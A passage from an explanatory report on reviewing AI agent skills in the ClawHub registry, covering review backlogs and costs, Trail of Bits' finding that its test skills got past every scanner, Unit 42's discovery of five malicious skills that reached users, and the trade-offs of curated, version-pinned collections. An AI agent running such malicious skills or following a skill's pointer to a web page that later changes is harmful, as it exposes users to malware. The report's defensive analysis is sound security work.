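| Malicious verdicts, and clean verdicts despite a VirusTotal flag | 2,053 | 513 |
| Verdicts in which the judge had low confidence | About 270 | About 67 |

One person could finish the third queue in about four months. It covers the errors that probably matter most, false accusations and missed malware, but it would not find malware that both VirusTotal and the judge missed.

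A well-funded registry can manage a backlog of 25,504 skills, but the daily flow is a larger problem. OpenClaw reports that ClawHub scans thousands of published versions a day. If it scans 2,000 and 38% are suspicious, as in the snapshot, reviewing each day's submissions would take about 190 hours, or around 43 full-time staff. Updates should be quicker to review than new skills because reviewers can focus on what changed, but a free registry would still struggle to pay for enough reviewers.

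### Curated collections

In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (June 2026), Trail of Bits argues against relying on scanners at all. It reports that its test skills got past every scanner it tried, and it advises organisations to curate their own collections, pin versions and control who can add skills. Malicious skills have also reached users despite scanning. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five on ClawHub that the registry had not blocked. OpenClaw removed them after Unit 42's report.

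The cost rule supports curation for users like the bank, whose threshold is too low for any scan result to meet. An organisation that needs 100 skills could review them all in 100 hours, at an hour each. One review would cover every employee who used the skill. If the organisation pins the version, employees keep the files the reviewer read until someone approves an update.

Curation also has weaknesses. Reviewers make mistakes, a pinned skill can still direct the agent to a web page that changes later, and employees may bypass a collection that lacks what they need. For a small company without security staff, Novaknown recommends a simpler form of curation, in which one person reads every skill before anyone shares it across the company.

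Hobbyists gain less from curating their own collections, because the harm a careful review is likely to prevent is too small to justify the effort. They can use a collection that someone else maintains, but then they depend on that person's judgement and on how quickly that person reviews updates. In either case, the curator can use scanner findings to decide which files to read first.
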